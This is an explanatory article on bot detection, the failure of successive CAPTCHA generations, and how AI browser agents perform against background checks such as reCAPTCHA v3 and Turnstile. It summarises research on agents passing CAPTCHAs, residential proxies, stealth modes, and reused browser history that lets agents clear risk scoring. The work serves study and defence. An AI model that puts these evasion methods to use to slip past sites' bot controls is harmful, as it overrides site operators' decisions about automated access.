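# What CAPTCHAs and bot detection teach about AI agents that browse like humans

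## What is bot detection, and why do AI agents set it off?

Bot detection is how websites distinguish human visitors from *bots*, programs that send requests without a person performing each action. For about 25 years sites have tried to do this, first with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and later by scoring browsers and accounts in the background. A *browser agent* is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms to carry out a user's task. It is hard to sort this way because it is a program, but the person who sent it may be a customer who wants to buy something.

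In TechRadar's *I tried to get ChatGPT Agent (and Gemini) to shop on Amazon*, technology writer Eric Hal Schwartz describes asking ChatGPT Agent, a browser agent from OpenAI, to buy dental chews on Amazon. He says the agent got only error pages and finally reported that network restrictions made the task impossible. When he asked it to buy the same chews from PetSmart, it worked through the site and its multi-step checkout without trouble.

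TechRadar attributes the failure to Amazon's robots.txt, a file that lists which automated visitors may fetch which pages. That can't be the whole explanation, because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary and the file doesn't produce error pages. Something on Amazon's side almost certainly detected that the visits were automated and refused them. A service that decides whether to admit, challenge or block each visitor to a site is called *bot management*.

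Amazon's refusal was deliberate, and in November Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still listed the company among retailers that block agents. Other refusals are closer to accidents. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) mentions general security measures and systems that mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies a site's content in bulk.

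How often bot detection stops an AI agent depends a good deal on the shop. In *I Gave My AI Agent $25*, Jozefiak describes an agent that spent five hours at four large Polish stores without buying anything. One store's bot check blocked it within milliseconds, but at another it failed only because buyers need an account. Larger tests had better results. In 2025 the consultancy Time Under Tension ran three browser agents through common shopping tasks, and they succeeded 79% of the time, according to AdNews' *Retailers unprepared for AI shopping agents*. Mediaweek's *Retailers risk losing customers as AI shopping agents arrive* adds that bot checks at some of the shops stopped legitimate purchases. *Back to Basics*, published in October 2026, tested an agent that never solves CAPTCHAs on a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites. Most sites let the agent in, but nine, some of them very large,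 blocked it so often that the researchers dropped them and their 20 tasks. Google Shopping blocked it in all eight runs.

### What a site can observe

A server receives a request and has to guess what sent it. The first clue is the network address, which every request carries because the reply has to go somewhere. An address reveals roughly where a visitor connects from: a home, a university, a data centre. If one address sends ten times as many requests as its neighbours, it may belong to a bot, or to a company gateway with hundreds of employees behind it. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes sites that guess at this and give a shared address a larger allowance. (Cloudflare runs a network that stands in front of more than a fifth of all websites. It also sells bot management, so it has an interest in the subject.)

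Bot detection can also let bots through. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test websites behind a range of defences and sent twelve kinds of software to them. Cloudflare's free bot protection admitted even simple download programs that identified themselves by name. The researchers think this happened because their university's IP addresses had a good reputation.

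Browsers also declare the name and version of their software. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that any program can copy this declaration because it is free text. Many browser agents don't need to copy it, because they use a browser built on the same code as Google Chrome, and their real browser name is the same one that millions of people's browsers send.

Scripts on a page can also collect screen size, installed fonts, plug-ins and software versions. Together these traits make a *browser fingerprint*, which helps a site recognise a browser and device. But a fingerprint describes the machine and tells a site little about who or what is operating it. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven browser agents on an instrumented website and found that three of them produced identical fingerprints when run on the same Mac.

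Sites also use cookies, which are small records left in a browser to recognise it later, and account logins. A successful login shows that the visitor had the password, but not that the visitor is the account's owner or even a person. According to Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026), American Express warned customers in November that agents which sign in with a customer's own credentials might no longer be able to connect.

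Behaviour is currently the most revealing of these signals. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier that used typing, scrolling and mouse movement to distinguish the seven agents from 56 students, and from one another, with almost no errors. They caution that later agents may behave more like people. Not all people behave like the students, either. Someone who browses with a screen reader, for example, produces a different sequence of events from someone who uses a mouse.

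Everything on this list comes from a machine that the site does not control, which is why Cloudflare calls such information "inherently imprecise". A bot-management service combines the clues into a risk score, which estimates how likely it is that a program sent the request, but no score proves that a person is there.

### What sites are afraid of

Most defences against bots target a particular kind of abuse. In credential stuffing, a bot takes user names and passwords stolen from one site and tries them on thousands of others, because people reuse passwords. Scrapers copy prices or articles in bulk. Hoarding bots buy concert tickets or scarce goods before people can, usually for resale. Some bots open thousands of fake accounts to use for spam or fraud. In advertising fraud, bots load or click advertisements, so the advertiser pays for an audience that doesn't exist.

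An honest shopping agent signs in with a stored password, opens a series of product pages to compare prices, and fills a basket faster than a person could. It may also create an account, and it loads advertisements that no person will look at. Agents set off bot detection mainly because nearly every one of these steps resembles one of the abuses above. An honest agent differs from an abusive bot in who asked for the visit and why, but a web request doesn't include that information.

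Some sites also object to honest agents. Cloudflare's list of reasons that servers try to tell their visitors apart includes stopping "automated actions being taken on a user's behalf", which fairly describes what a browser agent is for. TechRadar suggests that Amazon has a commercial motive, because a shop that sells through somebody else's agent loses control over what the customer sees, including the brands it promotes and the advertisements it sells.

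Even if a site's operator knew that a visitor was human, they still wouldn't know whether the visitor was welcome. Cloudflare writes, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." For example, a search engine's bot brings a site readers, while a person can hoard tickets by hand.

### Crawlers, scripted bots and browser agents

A *crawler* fetches pages in bulk, typically by following links, to build a search index or gather training material for AI models. Many crawlers request the raw page without opening a browser, so a site's script for inspecting the visitor's browser never runs and the site gets no result.

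A scripted bot controls a real browser, but it follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as opening a page, filling in a field, or pressing a button. It usually fails when it meets an unexpected puzzle or a redesigned form. Browser agents work in a loop. Software passes the current page to a language model, as a screenshot or as the page's underlying structure. The model picks the next action, the software carries it out, and the loop repeats with the resulting page, so programmers don't have to anticipate the form or the puzzle.

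A site may want to distinguish between an agent's user, who gives it a task, and the *agent operator*, the company or person that runs the software. In *The age of agents*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Lee sees the change from the past as individual users now directing bots that somebody else owns.

Fayolle and colleagues note that before agents, a site's administrator could keep a fairly stable list of well-behaved crawlers and block most other automation. The same administrator may now want to block crawlers that collect training data but admit a customer's agent. Cloudflare has rebuilt its controls to make this possible. Its *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) sorts AI visitors into Search, Training and Agent, and defines Agent as automated activity in real time on a person's behalf. That category includes browser agents as well as chatbots that fetch a single page to answer a question.

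A website can state such preferences in a robots.txt file, but the file cannot enforce them. In the experiment by Fayolle and colleagues, all six browser agents continued despite the file. Of the twelve tools tested, only one stopped, a scraping program that obeys such files by default.

### Where the agent runs

Some agents, such as ChatGPT Agent, run in a browser on the operator's own computers, usually in a data centre. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always connected through a single network, and an address-checking service marked 88% of its addresses as data-centre machines. Few ordinary shoppers connect from a data centre, so this sign is easy to act on, but it isn't dependable. Two other cloud agents, Skyvern and Browser Use, each connected through more than thirty networks, and the service marked only 1 or 2% of their addresses. Their operators advertise residential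 proxies, which relay a visitor's traffic so that it appears to come from a home connection.

Cloud browsers also tend to look alike. Wang and colleagues found that Manus, another cloud agent, had the same fingerprint on nearly 97% of its visits, with a machine that reported no installed fonts. One operator's machines may also be shopping for many customers whom the site can't identify. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes agents as intermediaries that hide the user from the server. If the site blocks the operator's network, it blocks all of those customers.

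The second arrangement runs the browser on the user's own machine. OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are complete browsers with an agent built in. The site receives a home IP address with a clean record, along with the screen, fonts and processor details of a real laptop. The main remaining signs of an agent are how it types, scrolls and clicks.

An extension goes further by adding the agent to the user's existing browser. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, for example, can act inside sessions where the user has already signed in, so the site may receive cookies it set earlier for a longtime customer. But a page can look for traces that the extension leaves in it, as *A Whole New World* (2025) notes.

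Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's bot detection on seven AI agents, and it caught one. Five of the seven ran on a local machine: Atlas, Comet, Claude for Chrome, and local versions of Skyvern and Browser Use. Skyvern and Browser Use are separate programs that control a browser through automation software.

### How much traffic is automated

Press reports in September 2026, including Rijo's, said that machines now make 57.4% of requests on the web. The figure comes from Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service. According to PPC Land, it covers the seven days that ended on 5 June, three months before those reports.

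Cloudflare Radar's *Worldwide Overview* defines the measure as the share of "HTTP requests for HTML pages". It covers only Cloudflare's network and excludes requests for the images, scripts and other files that a page loads. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) queried Radar's wider series, which covers all HTTP requests, and got a lower figure of 35.49% for July to September. The figure is probably lower because a person's browser fetches a page and then dozens of files to display it, while many crawlers fetch only the page. Both figures are correct, but they are shares of requests, not of visitors or data.

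Radar's 57.4% counts every sort of bot, including search crawlers and programs that check whether a site is up, although SiliconANGLE (2026) reported it in June as the share of AI agents. PPC Land also gives 50.6% for training crawlers and 10.7% for search crawlers, as shares of "the total". Those two add up to more than 57.4%, so they cannot be shares of all page requests. They fit a separate Radar chart, which divides crawler traffic by its declared purpose. At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put automated traffic at more than half and called agents the fastest-growing part of it, but did not say how large that part was.

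Estimates of bot traffic depend on the bot detection used to produce them. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* explains that Radar counts a request as a bot's if it scores from 1 to 29 and as a human's if it scores from 30 to 99, so an agent that passes for a person is counted as human. A change to the scoring can also move the statistics when the mix of visitors hasn't changed. TechnologyChecker suspects that this happened in September, when the figures for several unrelated countries jumped on the same day. Other companies count bots differently. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the French security firm Thales put bots at 53%, and that no provider can observe the whole web.

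### Adversary, ally or authenticated principal

A site that knows or suspects that a visitor is an agent still has to decide how to treat it. It can treat the agent as an **adversary** and either block it, as Amazon does with its error pages, or deceive it with misleading content. This policy works only as well as the site's detection, and the site loses any customer whose agent goes to PetSmart instead.

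A site can treat the agent as an **ally** and offer it pages that software can read easily or a checkout designed for agents. Walmart's site welcomes agents, according to Slashdot. Such an alliance depends on shared interest and can end. Walmart had earlier joined Instant Checkout, OpenAI's feature for buying things inside a chat, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that Walmart pulled out after OpenAI changed course.

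Or the site can treat the agent as an **authenticated principal**, a party with a verified identity and defined rights and duties. The agent must prove who it is, for instance with a cryptographic signature on each request. In the version Mastercard offers merchants, the card networks vet agents and list them in a registry, the merchant checks each arriving agent against that list, and the usual fraud checks, chargeback rights and dispute procedures still apply. Unlike an ally, which may get in without identifying itself, an authenticated principal gets in because of its verified identity, so the site knows whom to hold responsible if the order goes wrong.

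A site can take all three stances at once, towards different agents or for different actions. For example, it might let any agent read the catalogue but let only verified agents pay.

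## Why did each generation of CAPTCHA fail?

A site has to recognise a bot before it can treat it as an adversary, and for years the usual method was a CAPTCHA (short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart"). Designers tried distorted words, then scanned words, recordings, grids of pictures, and puzzles that the visitor has to drag or click into place. Researchers found ways for software to beat the first four, and by June 2026 general-purpose AI models could solve many of the drag-or-click puzzles. By 2010, spammers could also pay people to solve CAPTCHAs for as little as a tenth of a cent each.

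### A test that rests on an unsolved problem

In November 1999 the news site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their university thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won by 21,156 votes to 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. *CAPTCHA* (von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, 2003) uses the poll as one example of why sites needed a test that only people could pass. A more serious example was free email, where bots were opening thousands of accounts a minute.

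The search engine AltaVista already had a working test of this kind. Von Ahn and colleagues added a theory borrowed from cryptography. Nobody has proved that factoring very large numbers is hard, but mathematicians have long searched for a fast method without success, so cryptographers design ciphers that an attacker can break only by finding such a method. A CAPTCHA would use an unsolved AI problem in the same way.

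Their definition has two conditions. First, most people must pass, meaning that at least a share α of the population succeeds with a probability above β. Second, anyone with a program that passes more often than some rate η can convert it into a solution to a hard AI problem. A problem is "hard" if no current program solves it and AI researchers agree that a solution would be difficult to find.

One of their designs shows how the conversion works. The test displays two images and asks whether one is a distorted copy of the other. Someone with a program that almost always answers correctly could use it to recover the original of any distorted image, by comparing that image with every picture in the collection until the program reports a match. Passing the test therefore amounts to undoing distortion, which computers at the time did badly.

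Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs a win-win because either the test holds and sites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. But when a test breaks, AI research gains a method while the site is left with a puzzle that bots can solve.

Von Ahn and colleagues knew that tests would break, since many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. Their answer was that a site could then switch to another problem. They also noted that an encrypted letter may have to stay secret for decades, while a CAPTCHA only has to hold until the visitor answers. Both points are fair, but the plan needs a steady supply of new problems that people find easy, programs find hard, and a computer can generate and mark by itself. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that the difficulty of AI problems can't be raised the way a cryptographer can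 move from 1,024-bit numbers to 2,048-bit ones.

The theory also didn't cover the CAPTCHA that Yahoo was using. Nobody had proved that a program that passed Yahoo's test could read distorted text in general. It might only exploit a quirk of that one puzzle, which would leave the site open to bots and do very little to advance AI.

### Distorted text

Yahoo's EZ-Gimpy test showed one warped English word on a cluttered background. In 2003, Mori and Malik reported in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* that their program identified the word 92% of the time. It succeeded 33% of the time on Gimpy, a harder version that showed about seven overlapping words and asked for three. They concluded that neither test could still screen out bots.

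Two features of EZ-Gimpy's design helped Mori and Malik. It drew its words from a list of 561, so their program only had to find the listed word that fitted best, without reading every letter. The code that generated the puzzles was also public, as the theory required, which gave them a practically endless supply of practice images. In the paper that set out the theory of CAPTCHAs, von Ahn and colleagues had already reported an earlier version of this result, a success rate of roughly 80% against the best-known CAPTCHA, and welcomed it as progress in text recognition.

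A bot that fails a CAPTCHA can try again, so a success rate of 33% can be enough to defeat one. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, counted a scheme as broken once a program solved 1% of its puzzles. Designers had hoped bots would solve no more than 0.01%.

By then designers were concentrating on preventing segmentation, the step in which a program cuts the image into separate letters. They ran letters together, drew lines through them and added busy backgrounds. Bursztein and colleagues built one tool, tried it on 15 schemes from popular sites, and broke 13. The tool solved at least half the puzzles on five of them, including those of the payment company Authorize.net and the games company Blizzard. It solved between 25 and 49% on eBay, Reddit, Slashdot and Wikipedia, and a smaller share on the other four, though still enough to pass the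 1% threshold.

Some of these attacks worked without solving the segmentation problem. Several sites, including eBay, always used the same number of characters, so the tool could guess where one letter ended and the next began. Bursztein and colleagues advised sites to vary the length of the text and the size of the letters. According to a warning on the paper's download page, both the attacks and the guidelines are now obsolete because later researchers found general methods for breaking text CAPTCHAs.

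Only Google's own CAPTCHA and reCAPTCHA resisted the tool. According to the security site Darknet, Authorize.net and Digg moved to reCAPTCHA after the tests.

### Scanned words

reCAPTCHA showed two words. The service knew the answer to one of them and used it to mark the visitor. The other was a word whose text it didn't know, and visitors' answers helped to transcribe it. This was a clever way to find unsolved problems, since it collected words that software had trouble reading.

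Software still made some headway. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues tested a specialised program on reCAPTCHA puzzles. It solved 30% of 100 puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of 100 from late 2009, while people solved 75 to 90%. The program took 105 seconds per puzzle by default, but a faster setting cut that to 12 seconds with almost no loss of accuracy. By late January 2010, reCAPTCHA had changed its images again, and nobody had updated the program to match.

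Motoyama and colleagues thought this race favoured the defender, though they allowed that a technological breakthrough could reverse that advantage. In most of computer security, the attacker invents new variants and the defender has to recognise them. With CAPTCHAs, a site could quickly swap in a new puzzle, and the attacker then had to build a new recogniser.

In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) at Google built a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs. Google also ran reCAPTCHA by then, and when they trained a similar network on reCAPTCHA's hardest category of text, it read 99.8% of the words in a test set of 100,000. Earlier solvers separated the letters before identifying them. This network learned to do both at once from the raw pixels, so the tricks designers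 used to make letters hard to separate became much less effective.

The network trained on millions of CAPTCHA images. Google was well placed to have them, but an outsider could have bought a million human answers for about $1,000 at the prices Motoyama and colleagues had found.

Google replied that the text no longer mattered much. Engadget's *Google's latest Street View algorithm beats its bot-sniffing security system* (2014) reported that the company now weighed a number of clues besides what the visitor typed. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that distorted text had become mainly a way to get visitors to interact with the page, and that it was a much weaker test on its own than before.

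### Recordings and pictures

Audio CAPTCHAs play spoken characters for visitors who can't see the image. Bursztein and colleagues reported that, in their earlier work, a state-of-the-art speech recogniser solved no more than 1% of eBay's recordings, while a classifier built for the task could solve more than 75%. A designer who tested the puzzle only with ordinary speech software would have thought it safe. When a site offers both an image and a recording, a bot can choose whichever is easier.

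Picture puzzles require visitors to recognize objects, which seemed a much larger problem than reading 26 letters. An early example by von Ahn and colleagues showed a distorted photograph of an animal and offered 20 possible names. A program guessing at random would be right 5% of the time, above the success rate at which Bursztein and colleagues consider a test broken. Microsoft's Asirra avoided that weakness by showing 12 photographs of cats and dogs and asking the visitor to pick out all the cats. A random guess succeeds about once in 4,096 attempts.

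Researchers attacked picture puzzles as they had attacked text. Schneier's *Analyzing CAPTCHAs* quotes a study that explains why some picture schemes had already failed, presents new attacks on those that hadn't, and proposes a replacement in which people recognise an object from its surroundings.

Object recognition was also a central goal of AI research, and in 2013 Goodfellow and colleagues described dramatic gains in it. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) saw no reason to test AI agents on distorted text or fixed grids of pictures, because simple detection and classification models could solve both. Their sources for this include *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, a 2024 attack on the picture-grid version of Google's test.

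### People who solve puzzles for pay

All of these designs assume that a bot's operator will use software to solve the puzzle. Solver services made that assumption false by selling answers from human workers. When a spammer's program reaches a puzzle, it forwards the image to the service, a worker types the answer, and the program enters it on the site.

Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight CAPTCHA-solving services for up to four months and also signed up as workers. Prices ranged from $1 to $20 per 1,000 puzzles. The median answer took 14 seconds, and 86 to 89% of answers were correct at seven of the eight services. The researchers estimated that the industry could solve around a million puzzles a day.

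To find out where the workers were, the researchers sent puzzles in 21 languages, including Klingon as a control. The most expensive service got two of the Klingon puzzles right. The researchers also asked workers to type the current time, and 78% of the 1,583 usable replies matched China's time zone. Other results pointed to India, Russia and Vietnam. Pay fell from as much as $10 per 1,000 puzzles in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010. At one service, the 100 best-paid workers averaged $106 a month at the start of December 2009, but this fell to $47 after the service cut its bonuses.

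New kinds of puzzle barely slowed the CAPTCHA-solving industry. Microsoft put Asirra on one of its sites in December 2009, and within about five weeks a solver service was offering solutions for $4 per 1,000, twice its normal price. Its workers got 46.5% right, in a median time of 39 seconds.

Human workers solved CAPTCHAs so cheaply that software was hardly worth writing. The owner of one solver service, who had tried automation, called it "a big waste of time." Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 program with 30% accuracy would need 20 million successful solves before it became cheaper than paying workers 50 cents per 1,000. A site would notice and change its puzzle long before then.

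Since anyone could buy a solution, a CAPTCHA worked as a charge for entry. Suppose a service charges $2 per 1,000 puzzles and a spammer values each fake account at half a cent. A thousand accounts cost $2 and are worth $5, so the spammer makes $3. If the site requires three puzzles per account, the cost rises to $6 and the spammer loses $1, but every honest customer also has to solve three puzzles. Someone who values an account at a tenth of a cent would have been deterred by a single puzzle. For a ticket tout who expects $20 from each account, even thirty puzzles would cost only 6 cents.

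A CAPTCHA that adds only a small cost can still be useful. Motoyama and colleagues used an estimate that each spam email earned about a thousandth of a cent. If solving a puzzle costs a tenth of a cent, a spammer must send roughly 100 messages from a new email account to recover that cost, so a site can make spamming unprofitable by closing accounts sooner. Google had also begun to require confirmation by text message from people who opened several accounts. Gmail accounts had been selling for about $8 per 1,000 on the underground market, and afterwards they were hard to find at any price. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the text-message check prevented more bulk sign-ups than the CAPTCHA did.

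Paid solving is in one respect worse for CAPTCHAs than any software attack, because it works even though the test correctly identifies the solver as human. The solver is a person paid to get a spammer's bot through. CAPTCHAs make the opposite mistake with a customer's browser agent, which fails the test even though the customer is real.

### Puzzles that the visitor has to act on

The newest puzzles require a series of actions, such as sliding a piece into a gap, clicking icons in a given order, or rearranging tiles. Besides labeling images, a program must find the right spot on the page, move the pointer accurately and keep track of what has changed, which browser agents are built to do.

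Luo and colleagues assembled 225 such puzzles of 20 types, modelled on commercial ones, and ran the agent Browser Use on them with nine different AI models. People solved 93.3% of the puzzles, while the best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 25%, and GPT-4o only 5.7%. The agents tried each puzzle type once, so a single extra success probably raised a score by about five points, and the order of the models in the middle doesn't mean much.

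Cost was also a problem. The test with o3 cost $66.40. Even if that covered all 225 puzzles, each one cost about 30 cents, while a human worker in 2010 charged a fraction of a cent to solve an ordinary text CAPTCHA.

A year later the scores were much higher. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, June 2026), short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification", tested eight AI models on ten families of puzzle in a simulated browser. The researchers started with clean pages, then added irrelevant or misleading content around the puzzle, and then made the puzzles themselves harder. In the final tests, the models had to answer correctly with clicks and drags that fit the way the puzzle is meant to be solved. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

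| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

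Distorted text was the easiest type of CAPTCHA. Four models read all of it on a clean page, and Grok 4 read nearly all. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also solved 98% of the puzzles that involve picking out pictures in a category. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and even Opus solved only 55.5% of those puzzles.

The last two columns aren't directly comparable with the others, because only five families have harder versions and only eight support the check on actions. On those eight families, Opus scored 88.0% before the check. The check lowered its score by 64 points and Gemini's by 26. Song and colleagues conclude that producing a convincing series of actions is a separate skill from finding the answer.

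That may be right, but HLL has no human scores. A check that rejects nearly three quarters of one model's correct answers might also reject many people's, which would make it unusable for a site. The results are also noisy. GPT-5.4 solved 68.5% of slider puzzles on a clean page and 100% on a cluttered one, and its score on restoring scrambled tiles rose from 36.5% to 50.25% under a check that can only reject answers.

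The rise from 40% to 90% probably reflects a good deal of progress, but it doesn't measure how much, because the two benchmarks use different puzzles. Developers have released stronger models since June 2026, so HLL's low scores are no reason to think that any type of puzzle can still stop them.

### Why sites can't just make the puzzles harder

Von Ahn and colleagues' remedy for a weakening test was to give more than one puzzle. If a program passes one time in ten, requiring it to pass two puzzles in a row reduces its chances to one in a hundred. They proved that this works whenever people do better than programs, however small the gap.

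Requiring more puzzles takes more of honest visitors' time. A person who passes 90% of single puzzles passes two in a row only 81% of the time. A site can instead accept, say, seven correct answers out of ten, but then everyone has to do ten puzzles. According to von Ahn and colleagues' formula, the number of puzzles needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between people's and programs' success rates. If that gap shrinks from 50 percentage points to 5, a site needs about a hundred times as many puzzles for the same certainty, and once programs do as well as people, no number of puzzles can tell them apart.

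Harder puzzles have the same drawback: they lower machines' scores, but people do worse on them too. On the five families that have harder versions, Claude Opus 4.6's average fell from 97.75% to 62%. People don't get better at reading warped letters from one year to the next, though, while a working solver can be copied and improved. A site also has to consider its least able visitors. Von Ahn and colleagues noted in 2003 that colour-blind people might fail a test that depends on colour, and Motoyama and colleagues cite evidence that even fairly simple puzzles drive away a substantial number of customers.

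This trade-off was visible as early as 2011. Bursztein and colleagues cite an earlier study that measured people's accuracy on five of the text schemes. People were right at least 89% of the time on the four that the researchers' tool broke, but only 72 to 75% of the time on reCAPTCHA, which the tool couldn't break.

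## What do sites check now that puzzles no longer work?

Many sites have replaced the puzzle with a check that runs in the background and usually produces a risk score. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, for example, has no puzzle, and solver services do much worse against it than against puzzles. But an AI agent can pass if its browser has a long record of ordinary use, and a customer's agent may fail without one.

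### How a visit becomes a score

Sites check the connection, the browser's fingerprint, the visitor's behaviour and the visitor's history, which means cookies, logins and whatever the service has already recorded about the device or account. Besides a network address, the site receives a list of the encryption methods the visitor's software supports. The software sends this list before an encrypted connection starts, and different programs send different lists. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 21 variants among the browsers, bots and agents they tested. Cloudflare points out that sites can also use such evidence to track people for advertising.

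Contradictions in the evidence are often the best clue. If a visitor's browser identifies itself as one version of Chrome but has the traits of another, something has probably altered that identification. Fayolle and colleagues tested the "stealth" modes that some agents offer to make automation harder to detect. These modes often made it easier to detect, because they introduced such contradictions.

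As Google Cloud describes it, the page loads a reCAPTCHA script that starts collecting signals. When the visitor does something the site wants to protect, such as logging in, the script asks Google for a verdict and receives an encrypted token. The browser passes the token to the site's server, which sends it to Google, and Google returns a score from 0.0 to 1.0. According to Google's *reCAPTCHA v3*, 1.0 means the visit is very likely good and 0.0 means it is very likely a bot, so a high "risk score" means low risk.

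Google doesn't publish the formula. According to a post on Google Cloud's community blog, the models closest to the score are linear, meaning they multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, so engineers can trace a low score to the inputs that caused it. Some scores come with reason codes. Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites* lists codes for behaviour that matches an automated agent, unusually heavy traffic from one source, and use that differs from the site's normal pattern. Another code means the site has had too little traffic for a good analysis.

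The site chooses a threshold, and Google suggests starting at 0.5. If a visit scores above the threshold, it continues and the visitor notices nothing. If it scores below, Google advises the site to act behind the scenes instead of blocking the visitor, for example by asking for a second proof of identity at login or sending a comment to a moderator. A higher threshold stops more bots but also inconveniences more customers. Google also recommends collecting scores for a while before acting on them, because the system learns from each site's real traffic.

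Cloudflare's Turnstile runs small tests in the visitor's browser. Some make the browser do a calculation, which takes little computing for one visitor but a lot for somebody who makes millions of visits. Others check for quirks of particular browsers or for signs of human behaviour. In the mode Cloudflare recommends, the visitor may also see a checkbox, depending on the estimated risk. The site receives a token that is either valid or invalid, so it can't set its own threshold as it could with a score.

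In April 2026 Google made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense. Zhen (2026) told existing customers in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* that they would become Fraud Defense customers automatically, with no changes needed. The new product measures how much of a site's traffic comes from agents and lets the site write rules that admit or block them by risk score, type of automation or identity. For suspicious visits, it still offers a visible test, a QR-code challenge that requires a person to step in.

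### What solver services and agents can get past

*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) inspected the landing pages of 350,174 popular sites and found at least one of four bot checks on 35,786 of them, about a tenth. reCAPTCHA v3 accounted for 67% of these, the older reCAPTCHA v2 for 25%, Turnstile for 5%, and hCaptcha, another puzzle service, for 3%.

The total is an undercount because the survey looked at landing pages, and many sites put the check only on login or checkout pages. The 67% figure for v3 may also be too high. Google recommends running v3 in the background of ordinary pages, while puzzles usually sit on forms, so the survey was more likely to find v3.

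*Broken Gates* mainly tests the four checks on live websites. Ousat and colleagues built seven login pages with different versions of the checks and kept them online for more than eight months before the final tests. They then hired seven commercial solver services and tested each one 100 times on every check it supported.

All seven services passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time. Only two offered to solve hCaptcha. Both passed its easy puzzles every time, but one dropped to 58% on the hard puzzles. On reCAPTCHA v3, three services never scored above 0.5, and the other four did so 26, 30, 41 and 63% of the time. The average for all seven was 23%.

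Removing the puzzle wasn't enough to stop the solver services. Turnstile, like reCAPTCHA v3, has no puzzle, yet the six services that supported it passed every time. Ousat and colleagues think v3 did better because it scores the session in which the visitor arrives. A solver service produces its token elsewhere, so it carries little of the visitor's history.

An agent controls the browser that the check examines, so it may be able to supply the missing history. Ousat and colleagues tested eight browser agents, with 20 attempts per setting. They first ran six of these as supplied. One passed nothing, and another declined to fill in the login forms. Two cloud agents with built-in puzzle solvers got past reCAPTCHA v2 and some of hCaptcha's puzzles. The only agent that consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3 was an extension running in a person's ordinary browser.

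Ousat and colleagues then tested four agents that they could run themselves, changing the browser but not the agents. reCAPTCHA v3 rejected all four, with scores of 0.1, until the browser and account had a record of ordinary use. It then accepted all four, with scores between 0.7 and 1.0. The agents clicked and typed in different ways, some very unlike a person, but this did not affect whether they were accepted. The researchers conclude that acceptance depended more on the history of the account and browser than on human-like behaviour.

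That conclusion is strongest for v3. Turnstile's decisions depended more on how an agent's software controlled the browser, and it refused one of the four agents regardless of the browser's history. The paper is inconsistent about the version of reCAPTCHA v2 that stays hidden unless a visit looks suspicious. All four agents passed once they had the history, according to the text, but two of them still failed in the results table.

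A better AI model made no difference to the score. Ousat and colleagues ran two agents with four language models each, 100 times per combination. Depending on the combination, 55 to 99% of attempts finished the login, and every finished login scored at least 0.9. The other attempts failed because the agent didn't complete the form.

This changes what abuse costs. A solver service charges for every puzzle. An account with a good history is expensive or hard to get, but the researchers could reuse it repeatedly in these tests at no extra cost. They recommend that sites tie trust to a device or account in a way that an attacker can't transfer.

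### How far the test sites can be trusted

If an agent fails all 20 attempts in *Broken Gates*, that doesn't prove the check works, because 20 attempts are too few to rule out a success rate that would matter to an attacker. At the usual 95% confidence level, the agent might still pass up to about 14% of the time. Bursztein and colleagues counted a text CAPTCHA as broken if an attack succeeded 1% of the time.

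The finding about history is also limited to desktop Chrome, and the researchers describe only one established account. Their pages had regular harmless visits several times a week, which is very little traffic for a system that learns from it. A busy shop might get different scores for the same visitors.

Fayolle and colleagues got different results. On their test site, reCAPTCHA v3 admitted even the plain automation programs that a scripted bot uses, with no help from an established account. Their site was new, and Google warns that scores soon after installation may differ from later ones. That may explain the disagreement, but it also means that a shop can't use either study to predict what v3 will do on its own pages. Behaviour has affected v3's scores, at least in the past. Ousat and colleagues mention earlier work in which programs learned to move the mouse in ways that v3 scored highly,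 with success rates of up to 99.6%.

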